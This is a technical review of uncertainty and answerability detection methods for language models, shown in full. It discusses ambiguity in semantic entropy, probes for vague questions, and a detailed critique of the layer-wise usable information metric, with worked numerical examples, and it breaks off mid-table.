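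These guarantees no longer hold when a question has several valid answers. Suppose a model gives "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" a probability of 1/2 each. If the user asked the model to name either faction, and both are equally likely in the true distribution, the epistemic uncertainty is 0. If the user asked who won, the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no score computed from that distribution alone can distinguish them. The proof does not cover detectors that also use the wording of the question or the model's hidden states.

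To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution of answers from how often Wikipedia supports each one. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 occurrences for Elsa and 91 for Anna, giving probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They then measured how often an uncertainty score correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. Across six models, semantic entropy reached 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, but only 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67 on two sets of questions with several valid answers. Small predictors trained on hidden states did little better on those two sets, at 0.56 to 0.65.

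Matching a distribution is a stricter test than giving a right answer. A model that answers "Elsa" 98% of the time and "Anna" 2% of the time has 0.97 bits of epistemic uncertainty by this definition, even though both answers are correct. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data. Their near-random results do not show that uncertainty scores are equally bad at finding wrong answers. The triplet study tests that directly and finds a smaller loss.

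### Milder results on AmbigQA

Yang and colleagues had earlier found that ambiguity did little harm. Their dataset has 2,042 clear questions, such as who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. Each has several answers, and the model has to list them all. They compared the dataset's world-knowledge questions with AmbigQA, a set of search questions for which annotators recorded each reading and its answer.

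For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC of token entropy was 0.81 on single-answer questions and 0.70 on the clear questions with several answers. Within AmbigQA, it was 0.79 on questions with one reading and 0.76 on those with more. The AUROC of agreement among sampled responses fell less, from 0.88 to 0.85 on the clear questions, and was 0.82 for both groups in AmbigQA.

Yang and colleagues attribute the small effect on AmbigQA to the model choosing one reading of the question and answering that. Their grading accepts any of the recorded answers, so it doesn't treat choosing a reading as an error, whereas the triplet study does. The two results are compatible because an uncertainty score can predict whether an answer fits some reading without predicting whether it fits the one the user had in mind.

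Agreement may also have stayed useful because the model was asked for a full list. A model that knows all the judges can give the same list every time, but if asked for just one, it may name a different person in each sample.

### Ambiguity as a signal for predicting errors

One possible remedy is to estimate a question's ambiguity separately and use it to interpret the uncertainty score. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones. If â is the estimated probability that a question is ambiguous, the combined prediction is

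(1 − â) × prediction for unambiguous questions + â × prediction for ambiguous questions

A second version uses one error predictor and adjusts its output in proportion to â. The table shows PRRs for Qwen3-14B with the two-network version. "Annotated labels" means the system received the dataset's ambiguity labels instead of an estimate.

| Dataset and score | Without ambiguity | With estimated ambiguity | With annotated labels |
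|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, six scores combined | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, six scores combined | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The gains from adding information about ambiguity are large for semantic entropy alone but small when the system already has six scores. The ambiguity estimates were weak, with AUROCs of about 0.61 to 0.73 across models and datasets, but they helped semantic entropy more than the annotated labels did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label.

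The estimate may instead contain other information about errors. On TriviaQA, one of the six scores, based on how much a model's answers change when it sees its earlier ones, had a PRR of only 0.204. Adding the estimated ambiguity raised this to 0.568, but adding the ambiguity labels gave only 0.196, so ambiguity itself can hardly explain the gain. The researchers also warn that the scores may be optimistic, because they chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used to report results.

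In one example, a user asks how many levels *Pac-Man* has. The answer could be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. The predicted error probability was 73.8% using semantic entropy alone and 0.0% after adjusting for ambiguity. The lower probability is sensible if either number counts as correct. But a user who wanted the other number would still get an unhelpful answer, and the low probability would not prompt the system to ask which number the user meant.

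### Asking patients for details

In medicine, a missing detail can make an answer unsafe. Someone who asks whether to take ibuprofen for pain may not mention a condition that rules it out. Liu and colleagues therefore try to detect vague questions before the model answers. They had a language model rewrite clear questions from three medical datasets as vague ones, for example by removing clinical details. They then trained a probe to tell the two versions apart. The probe is a small classifier whose input is the answering model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

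Across four open models and three test sets, the probe had an AUROC of 0.887 to 0.9999, compared with 0.445 to 0.619 for semantic entropy. Answering with the probe took just over a second per question, while semantic entropy took 10 to 26 seconds.

The researchers simulated a system that asks for clarification whenever the probe's score exceeds 0.5. When the system flagged a vague question, they replaced the question with the clear original. Accuracy rose by 9.48 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from 4.79 to 17.50 points.

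This experiment probably overstates the practical benefit. Real patients may not know which details matter, whereas the simulation restored everything that the rewriting had removed. In addition, every question in the accuracy test was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would have done about as well. The test does not show how often the probe would lead to needless questions for users.

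The near-perfect AUROCs may also partly reflect the wording of the rewritten questions. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), a classifier using only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.94 on each of two sets that mix ordinary and unanswerable questions. Wording alone did not explain the results on mathematics problems with missing information, where probes trained on one of two datasets and tested on the other reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97.

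Those probes failed in conversations where users revealed their requirements one turn at a time. Retraining on such conversations made them accurate, but no better than the word-frequency classifier. Kamiński and colleagues then had models ask a question whenever a probe detected missing information. This did not reliably improve the final results over letting the models respond normally, and even perfect detection would have added little. The main obstacle was how the models used the clarifications.

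### Counting the answers a model knows

A single uncertainty score is not enough for a system to choose among answering, asking for clarification and abstaining. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) base the choice on how many valid answers the model itself can produce. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film.

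Their method, CircleClar, works with text alone:

1. Ask the model several times to list all plausible answers.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only that answer fits, for instance by adding the year of the film.
3. Have the model answer the rewritten question several times.
4. Keep the original answer only if the model returns to it reliably.

CircleClar abstains if no answers remain, replies if one does, and asks for clarification if several do. Across four models, including GPT-5.5, it made this choice better than other methods in most tests. Describing the rule in a prompt brought little consistent improvement. Most earlier ambiguity detectors were close to chance at identifying questions to which the model could give more than one valid answer.

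CircleClar still cannot catch a false answer that the model repeats consistently, because it passes the final check. The rule also depends on the model's knowledge rather than the user's needs. If the model had information only about the 2016 film, it would answer "Scarlett Johansson" without requesting clarification, even if the user meant the 1967 film.

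## What is layer-wise usable information, and how is it computed?

Layer-wise usable information (LI) scores a question together with its context, before the model writes an answer. It measures how much easier the question's tokens become to predict when the model reads the context first, and sums that difference across all the model's layers. Kim and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the context lacks information the model needs. LI adapts an earlier measure, V-usable information, which is a variant of Claude Shannon's mutual information.

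### Mutual information and encrypted text

The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the entropy of Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose half of a set of film reviews are positive and half are negative. The label then has an entropy of 1 bit. If the text of a review always determines its label, no entropy remains once the text is known, so the mutual information between text and label is 1 bit.

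Encrypting the reviews doesn't change this figure, because the definition puts no limit on computation, so an observer could break the encryption and read off the label. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020; not the group behind the inevitability theorem) use this case to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure for machine learning, because it counts information in the encrypted text that no realistic reader can use.

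A related result, the data processing inequality, states that processing X cannot increase its mutual information with Y. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

By this measure, decrypting a review adds no information, and a layer of a neural network adds none either, since each layer only processes the output of the layer before it. Yet developers build networks with many layers because this processing makes prediction easier.

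Mutual information is also hard to estimate from complex data such as text. One popular estimator cannot return more than the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch, so with 1,024 examples its estimate cannot exceed 10 bits. Another estimator's variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which compares the internal representations of neural networks, cites this difficulty as one reason to switch to usable information.

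### What a given family of models can use

V-usable information limits the observer to a family of models, V. It has the same form as mutual information but a different kind of entropy:

- H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprisal of Y that any model in V achieves without seeing X.
- H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprisal that any model in V achieves when it sees X.
- The usable information is the difference, I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

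In the film example, the best a model can do without the review is to give each label a probability of 1/2, so its surprisal is 1 bit. Suppose the best model in V gives the right label a probability of 0.9 for every plain review. Its surprisal is 0.15 bits, so the plain text has 0.85 bits of usable information. If no model in V can decrypt the encrypted reviews, the best one still has a surprisal of 1 bit on them, so the encrypted text has 0 bits of usable information.

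Decryption therefore raises usable information from 0 to 0.85 bits. By the data processing inequality, it could not raise mutual information. The two measures are equal if V contains every possible function. Usable information also depends on direction. Some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so X can help a lot in predicting Y while Y is of little use for predicting X. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that, for typical families, halves when the number of examples quadruples.

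They also prove that usable information is never negative if V satisfies a condition called optional ignorance: for any prediction a model in V can make, V also contains a model that makes that prediction for every input. In the review example, the best model without the review gives each label 1/2 and has a surprisal of 1 bit. By optional ignorance, V contains a model that reads the review and still gives each label 1/2. The best model that reads reviews does at least as well, so its average surprisal is at most 1 bit and the usable information is at least zero. Many neural networks meet the condition because training could set the weights on the input to zero.

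### A version for single cases

V-usable information describes a whole dataset. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced pointwise V-information (PVI), which scores a single input x with its correct label y:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g and g′ are two fine-tuned copies of the same model. The copy g′ learns to predict labels from inputs. The copy g trains on the same labels with an empty string (∅) in place of every input, so it can learn only how common each label is. PVI is the surprisal of the correct label under g minus its surprisal under g′. The average PVI over examples not used in training estimates V-usable information.

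A single PVI can be negative, even though the true average cannot. If g gives "positive" a probability of 1/2 and g′ gives it 0.9, a positive review scores 0.85 bits. If an annotator labelled the same review "negative" by mistake, g′ gives that label a probability of only 0.1, so the score is 1 − 3.32 = −2.32 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues found some wrong labels among the lowest-scoring sentences in a grammar dataset.

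A high PVI indicates an easy case. On three datasets, the cases that the language model BERT classified correctly scored 2.45 to 3.03 bits higher on average than the ones it got wrong. In all three, predictions tended to be wrong when the score fell below about 0.5 bits.

Kim and colleagues carry this idea over to questions about a passage, with several changes:

| | PVI | LI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts | The label | The tokens of the question |
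| From | The input | The context |
| Uses | Two fine-tuned models | One unchanged model |
| Reads | The final output | Every layer |

### The logit lens

Kim and colleagues obtain token probabilities from the lower layers by passing the hidden state after each layer directly to the output layer. This method is called the logit lens, and the blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*.

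The logit lens can work because each layer adds an update to the hidden state instead of replacing it. If h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and F_ℓ is the layer's update, then

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The final hidden state is therefore h_ℓ plus all the later updates. The lens sets those updates to zero.

In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the earliest readings were often nonsense or very simple guesses, while readings from the middle layers were usually fairly good guesses that later layers refined. Some predictions appeared much later. When a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the lens showed this only in the very last layers. This matters for LI because a passage can help predict a question by supplying a name that the question repeats.

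The lens works less well for other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the most recent input token.

They also measured the lens's bias towards particular tokens. For each layer, they averaged the probability of each vocabulary token over a large sample of text and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the same average at the last layer. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia-160M differ by only 0.0068 bits from those of Pythia-12B, a model 75 times its size.

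Belrose and colleagues give two main reasons for the poor readings. The later updates may not average out to zero, so leaving them out shifts the result. Layers also represent the same features in different ways, and the output layer fits only the last one. Their correction, the tuned lens, first applies a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ to the hidden state:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

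Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to match the reading as closely as possible to the model's final prediction, without changing the model. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than the correct next token, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model doesn't use. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) uses the tuned lens to read intermediate layers in models that answer questions about images.

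LI uses the uncorrected lens, so it needs no training. The subtraction in LI removes part of the distortion. If a layer's reading gives a token an eighth of the probability it should have, both with and without the context, both surprisals rise by 3 bits and their difference stays the same, but a distortion that changes when the context is present does not cancel. Belrose and colleagues did not test Phi-3 or Llama 3, the model families in the LI experiments, so their figures do not show how large this problem is in those models.

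Either lens also shows only part of what a hidden state contains. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained probes on hidden states and recovered almost every property of an image, including details of background objects that were not mentioned in the question. A low reading at a layer therefore means that the output layer cannot use the information there, though the hidden state may still contain it.

### The algorithm step by step

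Computing LI takes two runs of the model and no generated text:

1. Run the model on the context followed by the question, and record the hidden states at every layer.
2. Run it on the question alone and record them again.
3. At each layer, apply the output layer to the hidden states to get the probability of each question token, given the tokens before it.
4. Convert the probabilities to surprisals and average them over the question's tokens, separately for each run.
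5. At each layer, subtract the average with the context from the average without it.
6. Add up the differences over all layers.

As a formula, with H_ℓ for the average surprisal at layer ℓ,

LI(c → q) = Σ_ℓ [H_ℓ(q | ∅) − H_ℓ(q | c)]

(One line of the definition in the first version of the paper has the two terms the other way round. The line after it and the algorithm both use this order.)

Take an invented model with three layers and a question of only two tokens. At the last layer, the readings are:

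| | First token | Second token | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the context | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) | 2.0 bits |
| With the context | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1.5 bits |

The last layer contributes 2.0 − 1.5, or 0.5 bits. Suppose the same calculation gives −0.4 and 0.8 at the two layers below, and that an unanswerable question about the same passage gives −0.6, 0.3 and 0.4:

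| Question | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | LI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Unanswerable | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two questions differ by only 0.1 bits at the last layer (0.5 against 0.4), but by 0.8 bits in their sums over all layers. Kim and colleagues argue for reading every layer because the last layer alone can miss much of this kind of difference.

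Real scores are less tidy. Their main example is a children's story about a fish named Asta, who finds a bottle with a note inside. The story answers "What was the name of the fish?" but not "Were they excited?". Kim and colleagues give LI and the last layer's value for both questions under three prompts, and subtracting one from the other gives the total for the layers below:

| Prompt | Question | Last layer | Layers below | LI |
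|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answerable? | Name | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Is this answerable? | Excited | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Answer or "don't know" | Name | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Answer or "don't know" | Excited | −0.3 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| No instruction | Name | 1.2 | −8.0 | −6.8 |
| No instruction | Excited | 0.2 | −7.9 | −7.7 |

LI is higher for the answerable question under every prompt. With the first prompt, the whole gap comes from the lower layers, as expected from the argument. With the other two, nearly all of the gap comes from the last layer, and the lower layers mostly add a large negative number that is about the same for both questions. These results come from one story, so they don't show which pattern is typical.

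### Levels, not changes

Kim and colleagues say LI tracks the information a model gains and loses from layer to layer. However, the formula adds up the amount of usable information at each layer, rather than the change from the previous layer. Adding up the changes would give only the difference between the last layer and the starting point.

LI sums over layers, so it counts the same benefit at every layer where it appears. Suppose the context saves 0.5 bits per token from layer 10 onwards in a model with 32 layers. Over those 23 layers, the saving adds 11.5 bits to LI. If the saving appears only at the last layer, it adds 0.5 bits. LI is therefore the average saving per layer multiplied by the number of layers, not the number of bits that the context supplies, and totals from models of different depths are not comparable.

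### A score for the question's wording

At the last layer, the readings are the model's real predictions, and the LI term has a familiar meaning. Multiplying the token probabilities in the invented example gives the whole question a probability of 1/16 without the context and 1/8 with it. The pointwise mutual information of context and question is the logarithm of the ratio:

log₂ [p(q | c) / p(q)] = log₂ [(1/8) / (1/16)] = 1 bit

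Dividing this by the number of tokens, two, gives the 0.5 bits from before. So the last layer's term is the pointwise mutual information between the context and the question, per token, under the model. The terms for lower layers have the same form but use probabilities that the model never uses to generate text.

LI measures how much the passage helps the model predict the wording of the question. The calculation doesn't include any tokens from the answer, so a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal to answer the same question all get the same score.

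That is only loosely related to answerability. Someone who has read the whaling passage might ask what the 1937 treaty prohibited or what it was called. Both questions repeat "1937" and "treaty" from the passage, which should make both easier to predict, but the passage answers only the first. A passage may also do little to make an answerable question easier to predict if the question uses unusual words. Experiments are needed to show whether LI still separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

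Another difficulty is that LI uses an empty context as its baseline, so the model has to predict the question's first words with no preceding text. Almost any passage gives some clue to the language and style of what follows, so even an irrelevant one can change the score. The first version of the paper lists a score of 0 for irrelevant contexts as a property of LI, but this is true of V-usable information, not LI. An unrelated passage of similar length would be a stricter baseline.

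Averaging over tokens also means that adding an instruction can move the score toward zero, because Kim and colleagues append any instruction to the question and treat the two as one text. Suppose that at some layer the context makes each of 8 question tokens 2 bits harder to predict. The layer's term is −2 bits. Adding a 24-token instruction that the context doesn't affect changes the term to −0.5 bits, because the average now covers 32 tokens. This may partly explain why the fish scores are much closer to zero with an instruction than without one.

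### Why LI can be negative

The first version, from December 2024, also states that LI is never negative, but five of the six scores in the fish example are below zero. Reported averages are also negative, at around −4 to −5 bits in the 2025 version.

Negative scores for single questions would be no surprise, since PVI allows them too. Negative averages are different, because the theorem by Xu and colleagues rules them out for true V-usable information. The theorem doesn't apply to LI because both of its ingredients are missing:

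- The best model in the family: V-usable information compares the best prediction without X with the best prediction with X. LI compares two outputs of one fixed reading, and either may be far from the best.
- Optional ignorance: if the context only makes a layer's reading worse, a trained family could fall back on a model that ignores it. A fixed reading has no such fallback.

Ethayarajh and colleagues note that most neural networks meet the definition of a predictive family if fine-tuning leaves no parameters frozen. In LI, every parameter is frozen. Kim and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the pretrained model is already optimal for contexts and questions. That assumption is strong even for the last layer, and it is implausible for the lower layers because training did not optimize their hidden states to work directly with the output layer.

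A small deficit at each layer can add up to a large negative total. If the context raises the average surprisal from 12 to 12.25 bits at each of 31 lower layers, those layers together contribute −7.75 bits, close to the −8.0 and −7.9 in the fish example.

Kim and colleagues published the revised version in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Their method still reads the layers without training, so the guarantee is still missing. For the comparison model in PVI, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune a second model on empty inputs, while the appendix of the revised version allows the model as it was before fine-tuning. The proof requires the best predictor without an input, which that model may not be.

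A tuned lens would probably give better readings of the lower layers, but it would not restore the guarantee, because it is trained to match the model's final prediction, which is fixed. To satisfy optional ignorance, a trained reading would also have to remove the context's influence from a hidden state while keeping the influence of the question's earlier words.

LI can still work as a detector, since subtracting 8 bits from every score would leave the AUROC unchanged. But the negative values undermine the interpretation of LI as an amount of information available to the model, because such an amount can't be −7 bits. Zero also has no special meaning as a threshold.

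### Cost

Kim and colleagues report that LI takes 1.01 to 1.16 forward passes to compute, where one forward pass is a single run of the model over the text. The excess over 1 is consistent with the second run, which covers only the question. For a passage of 300 tokens and a question of 12, that run adds 12 tokens to 312, or about 4%. A system that answers the question has to process the passage anyway, so LI adds only the short second run and the readings from each layer.

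They compare this with 11 passes for P(True) and 100 for semantic entropy. The figure of 11 fits the procedure in the *Nature* study, which used ten sampled answers and one check. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which introduced P(True), showed the model five samples, which would make about six passes by the same count.

The figure for semantic entropy is much too high for the method as its developers used it. It is based on 50 samples per question and a prompt with 20 solved examples. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples and a prompt without examples, and Kuhn and colleagues reported that fewer than 20 samples are often enough. In the *Nature* study, the software drew each token from the 50 most likely ones, and the prompt for P(True) had up to 20 examples. Kim and colleagues may have mixed up these settings, or they may have chosen their own deliberately. If computation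 is proportional to the number of samples, using ten would reduce the estimate from 100 passes to 20, and removing the examples would reduce the computation further.

Counting passes can also overstate how much computation sampling needs. Software can process the passage once and reuse the result for every sample. With the same 312 input tokens and ten 10-token answers, the model processes 412 tokens, about a third more than for a single reading. LI is still faster, because generating tokens one after another is slower than reading them and semantic entropy also needs entailment checks. LI has no such advantage over perplexity or CES, and unlike discrete semantic entropy, it requires access to the hidden states.

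## Does layer-wise usable information detect unanswerable questions and ambiguous prompts?

Kim and colleagues claim that LI is lower for questions the passage does not answer and rises when a question comes with a clear instruction. Their AUROC charts favour LI as a detector of unanswerable questions, but some of their averages do not fit that claim. The effect of instructions may come largely from how LI averages over tokens.

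### Datasets, models and rival scores

The main experiments use three datasets of questions about passages:

- CoQA: conversations about a passage, in which a question such as "Were they excited?" can depend on earlier turns.
- QuAC: conversations in which the person asking cannot see the passage, so some questions have no answer in it.
- CondaQA: 14,182 question-answer pairs about what negated statements imply, with more than 200 different negation cues.

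Kim and colleagues use equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They run Phi-3 with 3.8 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, all without further training. Unless they note otherwise, their results come from the smallest model. They compare LI with these scores:

| Rival score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The model's own verdict | "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it can answer from the passage |
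| P(True) | The probability the model gives to its answer being true |
| Token entropy, with and without length normalisation | Uncertainty about the wording of the answer |
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement in meaning among sampled answers |
| PVI at the first or last layer | The effect of the passage on predicting the question, at that layer alone |

PVI and LI describe the question and the passage, while P(True) and the entropies describe the answers the model generates. The labels record only whether the passage answers the question, so they suit PVI and LI better.

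### AUROCs without published values

LI had a higher AUROC than every other method tested on all three datasets, and Kim and colleagues report that it also outperformed them on the other models. They show the AUROCs only in charts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

LI's developers acknowledge that supervised methods may do better, because LI doesn't learn from labelled examples. They say their aim is to understand pretrained models as they are, and that some users may still prefer supervised methods despite the cost. For comparison, Kamiński and colleagues trained probes to recognise missing information, using two sets of questions about passages, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. Probes trained on one set and tested on the other had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90.

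Llama 3 did better than the larger 14-billion-parameter Phi-3. Kim and colleagues attribute this to caution, because Llama 3 had a higher ratio of "No" to "Yes" responses when asked whether it could answer. That may explain a difference between the models' own verdicts, but it cannot explain a difference in LI, because the LI calculation ends before the model generates an answer.

The model's own verdict is also at a disadvantage in this comparison because it can take only two values. Suppose a model answers "No" for 60% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.75, the average of the 60% of unanswerable questions and the 90% of answerable ones that it classifies correctly. The probability the model gives to "No" would be a stronger baseline because it could separate a low-probability "Yes" from a high-probability one. Computing it takes a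 single run of the model.

### Was semantic entropy a fair rival?

Kim and colleagues explain that semantic entropy works well on many tasks but not on this one, because the models' answers vary so little. As an extreme example, suppose a model has to say whether each of 200 questions is answerable, and half of them are. In every sample, it says "Yes" to the answerable questions and "No" to the others. Semantic entropy is then 0 bits for all 200 questions, so its AUROC is 0.5, even though the model has classified every question correctly.

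The same thing happens with open-ended answers if the model reliably declines. If ten replies all say that the passage doesn't name the treaty, they share one meaning, so their entropy is 0 bits, the same as for ten correct answers to another question. P(True) has a similar problem, because a correct "No" should get a high probability of being true.

Semantic entropy predicts whether an answer is wrong, so it should not flag a correct refusal to answer an unanswerable question. The comparison shows that semantic entropy is a poor detector of unanswerable questions, but it does not show that LI is better at finding hallucinations. To show that, Kim and colleagues would have to label each generated answer as right or wrong and score both methods against those labels.

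Semantic entropy might still do badly in such a test, as it did when Tong and colleagues supplied the passages for SQuAD questions. LI would also have difficulty, because its score does not depend on the answer.

### Averages for answerable and unanswerable questions

With the instruction "Is this question answerable?", the two classes have an average LI of 0.322 and 0.321, a difference of only 0.001. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe a clear gap between the classes with and without instructions.

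The AUROC can be well above 0.5 even when the two averages are nearly equal. Suppose four answerable questions score 0.400, 0.400, 0.400 and 0.088, and four unanswerable ones all score 0.321. The averages are 0.322 and 0.321, yet the answerable question has the higher score in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A few very low scores among the answerable questions could be hiding a real difference here too, but readers cannot tell without the score distributions or the AUROC values.

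With another instruction, "Are you certain about the answer?", the result goes against the claim. Questions that the model correctly declined to answer have the highest average score, 0.509. A rule that treats low-scoring questions as unanswerable would therefore tend to accept them, although they are the clearest examples of questions it should reject.

Kim and colleagues interpret LI in two ways. They use a low score as a sign that the question is unanswerable, but they also describe LI as a measure of the model's confidence in its response. If a model is rightly sure that the passage lacks the answer, LI should be low under the first interpretation and high under the second. The 0.509 fits the second better.

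LI matches answerability better in the story of Asta the fish. When asked whether the question about the characters' excitement was answerable, the model correctly said "No", and that question's LI was −0.4, compared with 0.2 for the question about the fish's name. One pair of questions is weak evidence, but it shows that the relationship can change with the case or the instruction.

### Does rejecting low scores prove the point?

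Kim and colleagues also find that the AUROC of LI rises when they reject the lowest-scoring questions, which they take as further evidence that low scores indicate unanswerable questions. They count rejected questions as unanswerable in this test, and the value of the result depends on how they do so.

If it replaces the true labels, the AUROC rises even for a random score. Take 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions with random scores, and reject the lowest 20, of which about 10 come from each class. Relabelling all 20 leaves 60 "unanswerable" questions and 40 answerable ones. The 20 rejected questions score below all 40 answerable ones, and the other 40 "unanswerable" questions do so half the time:

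AUROC = (20 × 1 + 40 × 0.5) / 60 ≈ 0.67

The random score started at 0.5, and the gain comes entirely from changing labels to match it.

If the true labels stay in place and rejection only moves questions to the bottom of the ranking, a random score still gets 0.5 on average, so a rise would be evidence about LI. A simpler check would be to report what share of the lowest-scoring fifth is actually unanswerable. With balanced classes, that share would be about 50% for a useless score.

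### What "ambiguous prompt" means

In this work, an ambiguous prompt is a question with a vague instruction, an irrelevant one or none, so the model has little indication of what kind of response the user wants. The experiments therefore do not test whether LI detects ambiguous questions, meaning those with several readings, such as "Which side won that civil war?"

Kim and colleagues compare average scores on the same questions with different instructions. On QuAC, the averages are roughly:

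| Instruction | Average LI |
|---|---|
| None | −4 to −5 |
| Open-ended | −0.5 to 0 |
| "Is this question answerable?" | 0.32 |

They conclude that the model is least certain without an instruction and most certain when it has to answer yes or no. The models' performance follows the same order. But two unrelated rankings of three conditions would agree by chance one time in six, and a yes-or-no task is easier partly because a guess has a 50% chance of being right.

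A simpler explanation for the rise is that LI is averaged over tokens. The instruction comes after the question, and a token's probability depends only on the tokens before it, so the question's tokens have the same surprisals with or without the instruction. Any change in LI must come from the added tokens.

Let n be the number of tokens in the question and m the number in the instruction. If a is the LI of the question's tokens alone, and b is the LI of the instruction's tokens, the combined score is

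LI = (n × a + m × b) / (n + m)

If the passage has no effect on the instruction, b is 0, and an instruction three times as long as the question shrinks a negative score to a quarter of its size. On QuAC, the score would go from −4.5 to about −1.1, which could explain much of the rise with the open-ended instruction.

Averaging alone cannot turn a negative score into a positive one, though. Raising the score from −4.5 to 0.32 with an 8-token question and a 6-token instruction requires b to be about 6.7 bits, or roughly 0.2 bits per token at each layer of a 32-layer model. The passage must therefore make the instruction's words easier to predict. This is plausible because a passage followed by a question looks like a reading test, where "Is this question answerable?" is a more natural continuation than after an isolated question.

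If this explanation is right, the higher score reflects how well the instruction fits the format of the text. The format is the same whether or not the passage contains the answer, so this part of the score should hardly differ between the two classes. The instruction also dilutes any difference in the question's tokens, so that in the 6-token case a gap of 1 bit between the classes shrinks to 0.57 bits. Both effects would bring the class averages closer together, as with 0.322 and 0.321.

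One control would be to append an unrelated sentence of the same length, such as a remark about the weather. If LI rises about as much, the extra text itself is raising the score. A better test of whether clarity matters would be to place the instruction before the question, where it could change how the model predicts the question, and compute LI on the question's tokens alone. With the instruction at the end, LI on those tokens is the same regardless of the instruction.

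### Are all the layers necessary?

Kim and colleagues argue that reading every layer gives a better score than reading only the last. Their accuracy figures support this on SQuAD but hardly at all on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches:

| Dataset | All layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 74.78% | 51.78% |
| Natural Questions | 55.93% | 55.23% |

The gain is 23 percentage points on SQuAD and 0.7 on Natural Questions. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 55%, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, so the 0.7-point gain could easily be chance unless the test was much larger. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, and a threshold that suits the sum over all layers may not suit a single layer.

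LI has a reported calibration error of 0.187, against 0.398 for the comparison score, on 100 examples without an instruction. The difference is large, but both figures are imprecise. With ten groups of ten examples, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an expected error of about 0.12 if half the answers were right, because the groups are so small. Calibration also requires values between 0 and 1, but LI without an instruction averages −4 to −5 bits, so the result depends partly on how the scores are converted to probabilities.

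The first layer alone has an accuracy of 26%. Guessing gives about 50% in a two-way test with balanced classes, so the first layer does contain information, but the rule applies it in the wrong direction. Reversing every classification would give 74%, about the same as all layers together on SQuAD. The low accuracy could occur if, at the first layer, the passage interferes more with prediction on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones.

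The threshold could also explain the low accuracy. If the classes were unbalanced and every score fell on the same side of the threshold, the accuracy would equal the share of one class, which could be 26%. An AUROC for the first layer would help distinguish these explanations, because it would be well below 0.5 if the order is reversed but could take any value if the threshold is the cause.

LI adds all layers with equal weight, so a reversed first layer would pull the total in the wrong direction. Leaving that layer out or changing its sign would improve the score. But choosing the sign for each layer requires labelled examples, and LI's main attraction is that it needs none.

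The last layer also does better than LI in one of Kim and colleagues' own examples. They present two questions about Asta the fish, each with three prompts, and report that the last layer's value has no significant correlation with the model's predictions. The six results are:

| Question and prompt | Model correct? | Last layer | LI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, "Is this answerable?" | Yes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
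| Name, answer or "don't know" | No | 0.3 | −0.7 |
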